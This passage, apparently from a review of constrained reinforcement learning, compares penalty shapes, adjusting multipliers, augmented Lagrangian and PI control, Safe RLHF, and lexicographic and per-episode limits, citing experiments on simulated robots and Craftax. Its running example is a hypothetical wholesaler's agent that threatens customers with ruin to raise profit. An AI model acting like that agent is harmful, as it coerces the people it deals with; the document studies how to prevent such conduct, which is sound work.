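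Dai and colleagues also removed the multiplier and kept only the squared term. They took the comparison as evidence that the multiplier helps keep costs within the limit. This fits the algebra above, since a squared hinge by itself leaves costs above the limit.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, added a similar quadratic term to a method for tasks of fixed length because an ordinary hinge is inactive until the policy breaks the limit, which makes behaviour change sharply there. With five training runs per task, e-COP kept its average cost within the limits on all eight tasks. On five of them, it also had the highest average return of the methods that stayed within the limits. e-COP also changed how the policy is updated during an episode, so the squared term may explain only part of these results.

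Agnihotri and colleagues compared versions of e-COP that fixed the squared term's weight at 5 or 10 with versions that started at the same weights and raised them when violations were large. On two tasks, the versions with rising weights earned between 12% and 23% more reward. With either fixed weight, e-COP earned less on average than P3O, which uses a linear hinge, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. A squared term with a badly chosen weight can apparently do worse than a linear hinge.

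Both methods square the amount by which the policy's average cost exceeds the limit, not the cost of each episode. Squaring therefore does nothing extra to discourage a policy that is usually harmless but occasionally makes a grave threat.

### Logarithmic barriers

A squared hinge with a rising weight brings the agent down towards its budget from above. A logarithmic barrier keeps it below the budget by imposing a cost that grows without limit as the agent approaches. For the negotiating agent, the objective becomes

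b · x + (1/τ) · log(d − x)

where a larger τ makes the barrier matter only very near the budget. The agent stops at x = d − 1/(bτ), or at zero if that is negative. With b = 1 and d = 0.2, it chooses 0.1 when τ is 10 and 0.19 when τ is 100. With a b of 14 and τ at 10 it gets closer, to about 0.193, but no value of b takes it past the budget.

However, the logarithm is defined only when x is below d, so training has to start within the budget and stay there. Dai and colleagues object that IPO, an earlier barrier method, assumes this and that the assumption fails in practice. A barrier also cannot enforce a budget of zero, because no severity is below zero. The barrier's slope grows without bound as x approaches the budget, so a small error in estimating x can produce a very large change in the policy.

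*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the barrier's slope by replacing the last part of the curve with a straight line of slope τ. The line starts 1/τ² short of the limit and continues past it. The penalty is then defined everywhere, so training can recover from a violation.

The straight line also makes the marginal penalty constant again. If b is less than τ, the negotiating agent stops where it would have stopped under the full barrier, but if b is greater, the line is too shallow to stop it. With τ at 10 and b at 14, the agent makes the gravest threat, whereas the full barrier would have stopped it at 0.193.

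Yang and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots that had to move under a speed limit. They set each cost limit at half the cost an unrestrained agent incurred and averaged the results over six random seeds. Each cell below gives the average return, then the average cost.

| Robot | Cost limit | IPO (full barrier) | APPO | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,150 / 249 | 1,342 / 239 |
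| Walker | 333 | 3,138 / 344 | 2,798 / 336 | 3,572 / 313 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,966 / 505 | 3,469 / 460 | 3,752 / 449 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,835 / 476 | 3,373 / 449 | 3,747 / 432 |

The new method stayed within the limit on all four robots and earned 8% to 28% more than APPO. IPO earned the most on two robots but went over the limit on both. A full barrier exceeded the limit three times out of four, which suggests that its theoretical protection doesn't hold when training is noisy. The shape of the barrier may not explain the whole improvement, because Yang and colleagues also gave the agent a bonus for exploring near the limit.

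### A penalty that begins as a bonus

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), start from the same complaint that ordinary hinges act too late. In their method, IP3O, the penalty is negative while the policy is within its budget, so it works as a bonus for staying well clear of the limit. With z = x − d, the penalty is

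w · z if z is zero or more, and w · α · (exp(z/α) − 1) if z is negative

The two pieces meet at the budget with the same slope, w, so there is no kink. The bonus cannot exceed wα, so the agent cannot increase it without limit by becoming more cautious.

If w is greater than b, the negotiating agent stops at x = d − α · ln(w/b), or at zero if this value is negative. With b = 1, w = 2 and a budget d of 0.2, it chooses x ≈ 0.13 when α is 0.1 and makes no threat when α is 0.5. If w is less than b, it makes the gravest threat, as it would under a linear hinge.

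Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that a weight at least as large as the optimal multiplier gives a solution to the original constrained problem. The negotiating agent appears to be a counterexample. Its optimal multiplier is 1 and the weight is 2, but it stops at 0.13 or at zero instead of at the permitted 0.2. Stopping short may be welcome when the conduct is threatening people, but it means that the penalty is not exact.

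In experiments by Hazra and colleagues with a cost limit of 25, IP3O had the fewest violations overall in two of three groups of simulated tasks and came close to the best in the third. In tests on two running robots, an α of 0.1 brought higher rewards but frequent violations, 0.5 gave the best compliance at a reasonable reward, and larger values helped little more. They used a different α for each group of tasks: 0.5 for running, 0.1 for navigation among hazards, and 1 for a third set that included circling near a boundary and gathering objects.

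## The case for a stated limit and a weight that adjusts during training

Designers who favour a stated limit decide how much threatening is too much and set that as the budget, d. Training then finds the weight, now called a multiplier and written λ, by raising it while the system exceeds the budget and lowering it while the system stays within it. Designers therefore don't have to decide how much reward one unit of threat should cancel, as they would if they chose the weight themselves.

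The main argument for this approach is that a budget has units people can discuss. Anyone who knows Craftax can say whether eight units of wood per episode is too many. A penalty of 10 points per extra unit is hard to judge without knowing how many points the wood helps to earn. A weight's effect also depends on the reward. If the wholesaler switches from measuring its agent's profit in dollars to measuring it in cents, every gain becomes a hundred times larger, and a w of 10 must rise to 1,000 to have the same effect. A budget of 0.05 on the average severity of threats doesn't need to change.

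A budget is also easier to audit than a weight. An outsider can score the severity of threats in a sample of negotiations and compare the average with the limit d, without seeing the reward. If the designers had published only a weight, they would not have committed to a particular level of severity, so an auditor who found an average of 0.3 could not tell whether anything had gone wrong.

A budget of zero causes a problem for this method, however. Threat scores cannot be negative, so when d = 0 the measured cost is never below the budget, and λ can rise but not fall. Each false alarm from the detector therefore permanently increases the penalty's weight.

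### How training adjusts the multiplier

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its cost, averaged over the batch.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η · (cost − d)), where η is a step size.
3. Improve the policy on reward − λ · cost.

λ has a floor of zero because a negative λ would reward the agent for threatening whenever it was well within its budget. A very large λ can make the policy change too abruptly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, follow earlier work in dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ. When λ is 9, reward then has a weight of one tenth and cost has a weight of nine tenths.

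The update works well for the negotiating agent whose gain levels off (10x − 2x²). Suppose nobody knows that the right multiplier for a budget of 0.2 is 9.2. Training starts with λ = 0 and η = 1, and the agent finds its best policy in every round. At first it makes the most severe threat, so λ rises by 0.8 per round. After eight rounds λ is 6.4 and the severity begins to fall. From then on, each round removes a quarter of the remaining error in λ. After 23 rounds in total, the severity is within 0.01 of the budget.

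The agent exceeds its budget in each of those rounds. The multiplier also stops adjusting when training stops. If customers later become more dependent on the wholesaler and threats become more profitable, λ will not rise until the designers train the agent again.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

The method works less well when the gain is linear. Let b = 1, d = 0.05 and η = 0.1. While λ is below 1, the agent threatens ruin and λ rises by 0.095 per round. After eleven rounds λ reaches 1.045 and the agent stops threatening. It is now 0.05 below the budget, so λ falls by 0.005 per round until it is below 1 and the agent threatens ruin again. The agent then settles into a cycle of one round of the gravest threat followed by nineteen rounds of none.

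The average severity over this cycle equals the budget of 0.05, but no single round has that severity. Depending on when the designers stop training, they get either a harmless agent or one that threatens ruin. A smaller step size doesn't help. With η = 0.01, the agent threatens ruin for the first 106 rounds instead of the first eleven, and then in one round out of every twenty, as before.

The policy jumps in that example, and the multiplier can jump too if training solves for it exactly instead of taking small steps. The multiplier is meant to penalise any excess over the budget d as heavily as possible, so for a fixed policy its best value is the λ between zero and a cap that minimises λ · (d − cost). With a budget of 0.05 and a cost of 0.04, the expression is 0.01λ, and the best λ is zero. If the cost rises to 0.06, the expression becomes −0.01λ, and the best λ is the cap. Yu, Song and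 colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a bang-bang response and point out that it occurs even when the cost estimate is perfect.

Ordinary training avoids the jump by moving λ gradually, but then λ lags behind the policy. Apart from the floor at zero, λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past violations, where a violation is the cost minus the budget and can be negative. That sum is largest just as the cost comes back down to the budget. The penalty is therefore heaviest when it should ease off, and it pushes the cost well below the budget. The cost must then stay below the budget for a while before λ comes down, and λ may then fall too far. Control engineers call this integral control, and Zhang and colleagues blame it for the standard method's slow reactions, overshoot and persistent swings.

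### Smoothing the multiplier produces a squared penalty

An obvious remedy for the jump is to charge the multiplier for being large. Add λ²/(2β) to the expression it minimises, where β is a positive number:

λ · (d − cost) + λ²/(2β)

The slope of this with respect to λ is d − cost + λ/β. Setting the slope to zero gives

λ = β · (cost − d)

when the cost exceeds the budget, and λ = 0 otherwise. The multiplier now rises smoothly from zero as the cost passes d.

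But this is also the slope of a squared hinge penalty, (β/2) · max(0, cost − d)². A policy trained against this multiplier therefore behaves as it would under a squared hinge with a fixed weight of β/2, and the negotiating agent again exceeds its budget, by b/β.

The capped multiplier without the quadratic term is also equivalent to a fixed penalty, the linear hinge with weight λ_max. It adds a penalty of λ_max for each unit of excess and nothing within the budget. So a multiplier that training recomputes exactly from the current policy alone is equivalent to one of the fixed penalties. The ordinary multiplier instead carries over its value from earlier in training and keeps rising for as long as the violation lasts, so it can end up at whatever value the budget requires.

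### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian, which dates from around 1969, combines the memory of a multiplier with the quick response of a squared penalty. For the negotiating agent, the objective is

b · x − (1/(2ρ)) · [max(0, λ + ρ · (x − d))² − λ²]

where ρ is the quadratic coefficient. Whenever λ + ρ · (x − d) is positive, the part after the minus sign simplifies to λ · (x − d) + (ρ/2) · (x − d)², which is an ordinary multiplier term plus a squared term. The marginal penalty is λ + ρ · (x − d), or zero if that is negative.

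Take b = 1, d = 0.05 and ρ = 10, with λ starting at zero:

- The agent raises the severity until the marginal penalty equals its marginal gain: 10 · (x − 0.05) = 1, so x = 0.15.
- This exceeds the budget by 0.1, so the multiplier becomes λ = 0 + 10 · 0.1 = 1.
- The agent solves again: 1 + 10 · (x − 0.05) = 1, so x = 0.05.

The second solution is exactly on the budget without any increase in ρ, and λ stays at 1. The cycling also disappears, because the squared term gives the agent a single best severity.

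The method reaches the solution in one update only because the gain is a straight line. With the levelling gain and a budget of 0.2, each update reduces the excess to two sevenths of what it was, and the fifth solution is within 0.01 of the budget. The plain multiplier took 23 updates with a step size of 1. With a step size of 10, the same as ρ here, it would never converge, because each update would overshoot the right value by more than the last.

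The penalty begins once x exceeds d − λ/ρ, so a larger multiplier λ makes it start further below the budget d. In the example with λ = 1, the marginal penalty is already 0.5 when the agent makes no threats, so a customer with b = 0.4 receives none.

In the classic form of the method, ρ is also the step size for the multiplier λ. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, argue that this coupling can make λ grow too fast in deep reinforcement learning, where cost estimates are noisy, so designers have to tune ρ for each task. λ can instead have a step size smaller than ρ, but training then approaches the budget more slowly.

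### Proportional-integral control and its equivalence

Many practitioners leave the objective alone and change the multiplier's update instead. Proportional-integral control, or PI control, adds a term for the latest change in the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · violation + ω · (violation − previous violation))

Suppose the violation has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06, with η = 1 and ω = 10. The standard update would raise λ by 0.06, since the agent is still over its budget. PI control adds a term for the change in the violation, 10 × (0.06 − 0.10) = −0.4. Because the violation is shrinking quickly, this term outweighs the standard update, and λ falls by 0.34.

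Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that this brake is closely related to the squared term. Over training, the successive changes in the violation add up to the latest violation, apart from a constant that can be included in the starting value of λ. The multiplier is therefore a running total of violations plus ω times the current violation. The slope of the augmented Lagrangian has the same form, with ρ in place of ω.

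When the constraint is an equality, so that the cost must be exactly d, both methods take the policy through the same sequence of updates, provided that ω = ρ and the starting values are suitable. This holds for any optimiser that uses only gradients, including Adam. The result is weaker for a budget, which is an inequality. The two methods apply the floor at zero at different points, so their paths differ. But under a standard regularity condition they have the same locally stable solutions, meaning solutions that a method settles at if it starts close enough.

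This gives PI control a justification it previously lacked. The standard multiplier update may be unable to settle at some solutions of a non-convex problem. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that PI control can settle at any strict local solution that meets the usual regularity conditions, provided ω is large enough and the step sizes are small enough. A larger ω also damps oscillation, and beyond some finite value it removes oscillation near the solution. But too large an ω makes the problem ill-conditioned, as a heavy squared penalty does, and the right value depends on a solution that nobody knows in advance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest adjusting ω with the schedules long used for ρ in augmented Lagrangian methods.

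The equivalence requires one gradient-only policy step for each multiplier update. If the policy takes several steps while λ stays fixed, only the first matches the augmented Lagrangian. The rest optimise the ordinary objective, without the squared term's stabilising curvature. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in such cases. The one-step requirement is a considerable restriction because PPO, the training algorithm behind most of the methods below, normally takes many policy steps on each batch. Good results from PI control in that setting therefore need further explanation.

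### Three designs from 2026

Researchers have continued to look for multipliers that react sooner. Yu and colleagues' method, SDLA, discards the running total and computes λ afresh after each batch. It uses the quadratic term λ²/(2β) along with two measures of cost. One is the plain average. The other, m, gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised reward, which are presumably the episodes that training is about to make more common. At their default setting, an episode that scores 5 points higher than another gets about 150 times the weight. Unless λ is at zero or its cap, it satisfies

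cost + m = d + λ/β

If every episode has the same cost, then m equals that cost and λ = β · (2 · cost − d), so SDLA amounts to a squared hinge with its threshold at half the budget, d/2. With the default β of 0.1 and a budget of 25, λ is 2.5 when the cost reaches the budget. A task that needs a larger multiplier would exceed the budget. Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA finds the constrained solution exactly if β has the right value, but that value depends on the optimal multiplier, which the method was meant to find. For other values of β, they bound how far the cost exceeds the budget and how much reward is lost.

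Zhang and colleagues' method, ADRC, comes from control engineering. An observer estimates the combined effect of everything other than the multiplier λ that moves the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy, and the update to λ compensates for these effects. The method also relaxes the budget early in training by starting the target at the agent's current cost and lowering it smoothly to d, so that λ does not have to close a large gap at once. If the target is held at d throughout, the formula for λ reduces to PID control, which is PI control plus a term for how fast the violation is changing. Any advantage over PID must therefore come from the moving target and how ADRC sets its gains.

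CSPO, by Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the standard multiplier and adds a squared hinge divided by the squared length of the cost's gradient. The correction is therefore weaker the more a small change in the policy changes the cost. A setting α between 0 and 1 gives the fraction of the violation that a correction is meant to remove. The added term is zero within the budget, so, unlike SDLA's early penalty, it does not change the solutions of the constrained problem.

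### Violations during training

Zhang and colleagues compared the standard multiplier, PID control and ADRC on two simulated tasks for wheeled robots, with four underlying training algorithms. All three methods reduced violations, but by very different amounts. The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost was over the limit.

| Task and algorithm | Standard | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
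| CarPush, PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| CarPush, DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |

ADRC had the lowest rate in every row, but on RacecarGoal its advantage when used with DDPG and TD3 is within the variation between runs. Even in the best result, the agent was over its limit for 29% of training.

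SDLA had much lower rates on easier-looking tasks, in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. With PPO, it cut the share of updates over the limit from 39% to 7% for the Ant robot and from 42% to 13% for Walker2d. Its multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as the standard one, so a steady multiplier doesn't necessarily mean a steady cost. On these tasks, reacting quickly seems to have mattered more than keeping the multiplier steady.

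Starting the penalty early does not explain all of SDLA's improvement. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that always used half the budget as its reference point, whatever the current cost. It exceeded the limit in 25% of updates on Ant, compared with 7% for SDLA, and in 74% on the Swimmer robot, compared with 27%.

Belouadah and colleagues measured how many epochs, or rounds of training, each method took to get back within its limit after a violation. Across nine tasks, the averages ranged from 5.1 to 26.3 epochs for PPO with a standard multiplier, from 2.3 to 8.2 for CSPO, and from 3.0 to 5.2 for APPO, the augmented Lagrangian method of Dai and colleagues. APPO was faster than CSPO on three tasks, including HalfCheetah, where it took 3.2 epochs and CSPO took 8.2. Most of the gain in speed therefore seems to come from having a squared term. CSPO's gradient scaling may help in other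 ways, since CSPO had fewer separate violations than APPO on all nine tasks.

The newer methods offer less benefit if only the finished agent matters. In Yu and colleagues' tests with a limit of 25, PPO with a standard multiplier finished within the limit on four of five running tasks, and its return on Ant was 3,206, compared with 3,200 for SDLA. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, PPO with a standard multiplier finished within the limit on five of nine tasks and exceeded it by less than 2 on three others. CSPO finished within the limit on all nine, usually with a high return, but its return on HalfCheetah was 2,008, while PID control reached 2,798, also within the limit. The case for the newer methods is therefore strongest when violations during training do real harm, as they would if the negotiating agent learned on live customers.

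Yu and colleagues also tested SDLA on HASARD, a set of visual tasks in which the agent sees through a simulated camera. SDLA was the only method to meet the average budget in all 18 settings. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the competing methods' results came from archived runs, mostly three per setting, while SDLA's came from five new runs.

### Sensitivity to the starting value and step size

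With an adjusting multiplier, designers don't have to choose w, but they must choose the multiplier's starting value and step size. Belouadah and colleagues varied both. With the standard multiplier, a high starting value often produced an overcautious agent, and a low one could lead to long violations or swings in cost. CSPO reached similar final results from any starting value between 0.001 and 0.05. Starting at 0.1, it earned less and kept leaving part of its budget unused. Changing the step size mostly affected CSPO's early training, but it made the standard method visibly less stable. The paper reports these comparisons as training curves, without summary numbers.

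SDLA recomputes λ each time, so it starts at λ = 0 and needs no step size for the multiplier, but it does need a value for β. On Ant, Yu and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 to infinity, where the quadratic term disappears. The final average cost stayed under the limit for every value and the reward varied by less than 4%, although λ moved about nine times as much at the upper end of the range. One robot task is limited evidence, but it suggests that β is fairly easy to set there.

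ADRC is also sensitive to its settings, although Zhang and colleagues criticise PID control for depending on carefully chosen gains. When they varied one of ADRC's gains from 0.01 to 1 on RacecarGoal with PPO, the violation rate went from 20% to 70%. Varying how fast the relaxed budget tightens moved the rate between 33% and 63%. Every setting they tested still did better than the PID and standard versions, which had rates of 79% and 84%, but a poor choice lost much of the benefit.

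CSPO also adds a new setting, α, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. A version that sets α from the size of the current violation complied about as well but did not consistently earn more reward.

### Safe RLHF and language models

Safe RLHF brought the adjusting multiplier, λ, to language models in 2023. Human annotators compare pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements train a cost model. The language model then learns to maximise the helpfulness score minus λ times the harm score, with a limit on the average harm score.

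Separate scores have an advantage that doesn't depend on the multiplier. An annotator who must give one overall verdict on a helpful but menacing reply has to weigh helpfulness against menace, and different annotators will weigh them differently. If annotators judge the two separately, the designers make that trade-off once, by setting the limit, and can change it without collecting new judgements.

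The original experiments used a seven-billion-parameter model and are now mainly of historical interest. Pandit and colleagues' 2025 successor kept the separate harm score but went back to a fixed weight, and human judges preferred its replies. The 2026 tests of SDLA, ADRC and CSPO all used simulated agents, so they don't show whether a better multiplier would reverse that result for language models.

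Safe RLHF also weakens the argument that limits have meaningful units. Its cost model gives positive scores to replies it classes as harmful and negative scores to those it classes as harmless, so a limit of zero has a clear meaning, but a limit of 0.5 or −0.5 doesn't because the scale is a by-product of training the model. The limit also applies to the average score, so very harmless replies can offset harmful ones. Designers who want a limit that outsiders can debate would do better to limit something countable, such as the share of replies that reviewers judge to be threats.

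## The case for limits that no amount of reward can outweigh

People who favour a non-compensatory rule want neither reward nor good conduct elsewhere to make up for a violation. If the wholesaler's agent threatens a customer with ruin, the customer is no better off if the threat earns the wholesaler a lot of money or if the agent is polite to everyone else for the rest of the week.

With a fixed penalty weight, high reward can make up for threats, and harmless negotiations can offset a grave threat. A limit on the average penalty stops reward from making up for threats, but harmless negotiations can still bring the average down enough to allow a grave one.

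### Reasons for an absolute limit

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues that AI systems would be safer with absolute constraints, which forbid an act however much value it would produce. Absolutists in moral philosophy hold, for example, that no number of cured headaches could justify a killing. Barrington sets aside whether absolutism is true.

One argument for such limits is that when a system favours a terrible action, its objective is probably at fault. Suppose the wholesaler thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that it would want its agent to threaten a customer with ruin, and one chance in 100 that a fault in the objective makes the agent favour such threats. If the agent then favours one, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the objective is at fault. A flat prohibition would block about a hundred mistaken threats for every threat the wholesaler would have wanted.

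This argument weakens as the conduct becomes less extreme. If the wholesaler would, in half of all negotiations, welcome a blunt warning about late deliveries, an agent's plan to give one is not evidence of a fault. The argument therefore supports absolute limits only on acts that designers are nearly certain they would never want.

Barrington also considers a duty safer than an exaggerated belief about human value. Designers could try to stop an AI from replacing humanity with happier beings by training it to believe that humans are worth more than any number of such beings. If that belief is false, the AI may find evidence against it and drop it, or keep it and draw strange conclusions from it. An AI with a duty not to cause human extinction could have accurate beliefs about value and still refuse to replace humanity.

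Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* gives a different reason to distrust a single score. Philosophers have found sets of ethical principles that seem compelling individually but together rank outcomes in a circle, with each outcome better than the next and the last better than the first. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order, so it has to break at least one of the principles, whatever exchange rate it sets between the competing goods.

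Eckersley's argument also counts against many absolute limits. A rule that compares threats first and reward second still ranks all outcomes in a single order, so the theorems apply to it too. Extreme Priority, one of the conclusions treated as troubling in the theorems, has much the same form as an absolute limit. It is the claim that no number of very happy lives can compensate for a slight loss to one person whose life is barely worth living.

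Eckersley's remedy is to let the system be uncertain, either by treating some outcomes as incomparable or by assigning a probability to one being better than another. When it cannot decide, it could ask a human or search for a clearly better action, though Eckersley concedes that none of the options is ideal. The uncertainty has a minimum size, so if four principles form a circle, at least one must have at least a 25% chance of being violated.

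### Absolute, lexicographic and thresholded rules

An absolute rule for the negotiating agent might forbid any threat with a severity above 0.2. The agent then picks the most profitable action still allowed. If the rule forbids every available action, it doesn't specify what the agent should do.

A lexicographic rule ranks actions by threat score, lowest first, and uses reward only to break ties. The negotiating agent therefore never threatens, however large its gain b per unit of severity.

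A thresholded lexicographic rule treats all scores up to the threshold as equal. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent chooses a severity of 0.2 whether b is 6 or 14. Both customers therefore receive the same threat, whereas under a squared penalty the customer who depended more on the wholesaler received the more severe one. If every available action scores above the threshold, the agent picks the least threatening one.

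*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents training algorithms based on lexicographic ordering. In one family of these algorithms, the agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions whose estimated safety is within a small tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the highest estimated task reward. Without the tolerance, tiny errors in the safety estimates would decide almost every choice, because learned estimates are rarely exactly equal.

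Small tolerances can add up over an episode. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss of safety is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss could be as large as 1. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how tolerances, whether absolute or relative, can also leave an agent unable to reach its goal.

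Lexicographic training has an advantage over a budget when designers don't know how safe an agent can be. Suppose false alarms give even the most careful negotiator an average threat score of 0.03. A budget of 0.02 would be impossible to meet, and a budget of 0.1 would allow more threatening than necessary. Lexicographic training lowers the score as far as it can, to 0.03, and then seeks the highest reward available at that score. Skalse and colleagues guarantee this only for the finished agent, not during training.

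In practice, these methods can be close to the adjusting multiplier. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as "safety first, then performance". The method trains an agent on recorded data, first to minimise expected cost and then to maximise reward while a multiplier keeps expected cost within a budget. Like any limit on expected cost, this budget allows grave threats if they are rare enough.

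A weighted sum can also behave lexicographically if the reward has a ceiling and violations have a minimum size. Suppose the negotiating agent can never gain more than 10 and the mildest threat scores 0.05. If the penalty is the threat's score times a weight, any weight above 200 rules out every threat, because even the mildest would incur a penalty of more than 10.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this idea to an AI assistant that should accept human correction. The assistant has five scores, in descending order of weight: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that gains on the lower scores cannot make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-step model then always defers. If the assistant learns its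 scores or plans imperfectly, the guarantee becomes an upper bound on the probability of failure, and this bound grows in proportion to the errors.

### Judging each episode by itself

Designers can apply a limit either to the average over episodes or to each episode separately. An agent that threatens ruin in one negotiation out of ten meets an average budget of 0.2, but if the same budget applies to each negotiation, the agent breaks it one time in ten. (A squared penalty on each episode's score also bears more heavily on such an agent, because it takes in the variance.)

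Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley tested how much this matters in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (August 2026), the source of the Craftax examples. They gave the agent three dilemmas. No Killing is the task with the cows, where the agent can also get food by growing plants. Sustainability is the task with the budget of eight units of wood. In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away is a violation, while closer kills count as self-defence.

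They compared four training methods:

- the fixed penalty of 10 points per violation, with or without an early end to the episode;
- the same penalty multiplied by a weight of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, with no early ending;
- an adjusting multiplier that limits average violations per episode to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4;
- a per-episode rule that withdraws credit for reward once the episode exceeds its budget.

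Singh and his colleagues trained each version three times, with a different random seed and a billion steps each time. They then ran all the agents in a version of the game that counted violations without penalising them or ending the episode. This gave about 2,400 episodes for each setting.

### The formula for withdrawing credit

The per-episode rule gives each episode the score

σ(12 · (k + 0.5 − v)) · R − ρ · v

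where R is the return from the game, v is the number of violations, k is the budget, and ρ is a charge per violation. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) acts as a smooth switch. It is close to 1 while the episode is within its budget and close to 0 once it is over.

When k = 1, ρ = 1 and the return is 34, the score is 34 with no kills, about 32.9 with one and about −1.9 with two. The first kill lowers the score by about 1 point and the second by about 35.

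The limit is not quite absolute, because the switch still lets through 0.25% of the return after a second kill. But an episode with two kills would need a return of about 14,000 to match one with one kill and a return of 34. Average returns were between about 30 and 37.

The penalty for a kill within the budget is only 1 point because a kill is worth about 2.5 points to the agent. A penalty of 10 would have discouraged even the one kill that the budget permits. A stricter version of the rule, with a budget of zero, uses a penalty of 10.

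During training, the reward at each step is the change in this score since the previous step, so the rewards add up to the score for the whole episode. The agent also receives running totals of its return and violations. Once it exceeds its violation budget, further task reward barely raises its score, so it has no incentive to kill again but also little incentive to continue the task.

The running totals gave this agent information that the others lacked. Singh and his colleagues therefore also trained fixed-weight agents that received the same totals. These agents' worst episodes resembled those of ordinary fixed-weight agents, so the extra information doesn't explain the results.

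### Results for No Killing

The unrestrained agent had an average return of 37.05 and killed at least one passive creature in 95% of episodes. Each method could bring violations close to zero, but doing so lowered return by 5 to 6 points. The table compares agents that still killed sometimes and had similar returns.

| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
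|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode rule, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Multiplier, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent never killed three creatures in an episode, while the other two agents sometimes did. A weight of 0.1 on a 10-point penalty deducts 1 point per kill, the same as the per-episode rule within its budget. For the second kill, the fixed weight still deducts only 1 point, while the per-episode rule deducts more.

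The fixed-weight agent is not a close match, however. Singh and his colleagues regard the comparison as favourable to that agent because it had the higher return. But it also killed nearly twice as often per step as the per-episode agent, and more kills overall would usually make the worst episodes worse under any method. Another fixed-weight agent, with a return of 32.9, averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes. Interpolating between the two fixed-weight agents gives an estimate of roughly 1.7 kills at a return of 34.2, so the per-episode rule still does better, but by a smaller margin than in the table. Its advantage over the multiplier is small and is based on three training runs for each.

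A larger budget brought no benefit. As the budget rose from 1 to 2 to 4, the average return fell slightly, from 34.15 to 34.00 to 33.24, while kills in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 to 2.10. Most of the incentive to kill seems to come from the first kill.

### Why the averages looked the same

When Singh and his colleagues plotted average return against average violations, all four methods fell on roughly the same curve. This is expected if training works well. For any weight w, the fixed-weight agent maximises average return minus w times average violations, so no other agent, including one trained with the per-episode rule, can beat it on that sum. If another method had appeared to do better, it would probably have been because the fixed-weight agents were poorly tuned.

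Averages also ignore how violations are spread, so the experimenters had to count the violations in each episode to see any difference.

### The other two dilemmas

The gap was larger in Sustainability. At average returns of about 34.5, the per-episode agent exceeded its budget of one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the multiplier. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the per-episode agent and 3.73 for the multiplier.

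But this was a weaker test of the budget. An extra unit of wood was worth only about 1.1 points and the charge was 1 point, so the agent had little reason to use its allowance. One training run also collapsed. In that range, a single heavy fixed weight had the best averages.

Proportional Force could not distinguish between the methods, because even the unrestrained agent made only about 1.4 forbidden kills per 100,000 steps. It did show a danger in learning a rule from examples. The experimenters had also trained a small network to imitate the strict rule by comparing pairs of episodes, but no example for this dilemma contained more than one violation. At a return of 40, the network scored an episode with three violations (−21.9) better than an episode with one (−26.2).

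All these results come from one game. The study also didn't test a squared penalty on each episode's total, which might have worked about as well. With a weight of 1, that penalty subtracts 1 point for the first kill and 3 more for the second. If each kill earned 2.5 points, the agent would gain from the first but not the second, as under the per-episode rule with a budget of one. If the second kill earned 5 points, the agent would gain from it under the squared penalty, but the per-episode rule would still forbid it. The experiment therefore supports judging each episode by itself, but doesn't show whether the limit must be one that reward cannot outweigh.

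### When every action carries some risk

Almost any firmly worded message has some chance of being a threat. An agent forbidden to take any such risk could not negotiate, but a rule against only those messages that are certain to be threats would allow one with a 99% chance of being a threat. A purely lexicographic agent has a similar problem because it minimizes this risk before it considers profit. It prefers a message with a 1% risk to one with a 1.1% risk whatever the difference in profit, and it prefers silence to both.

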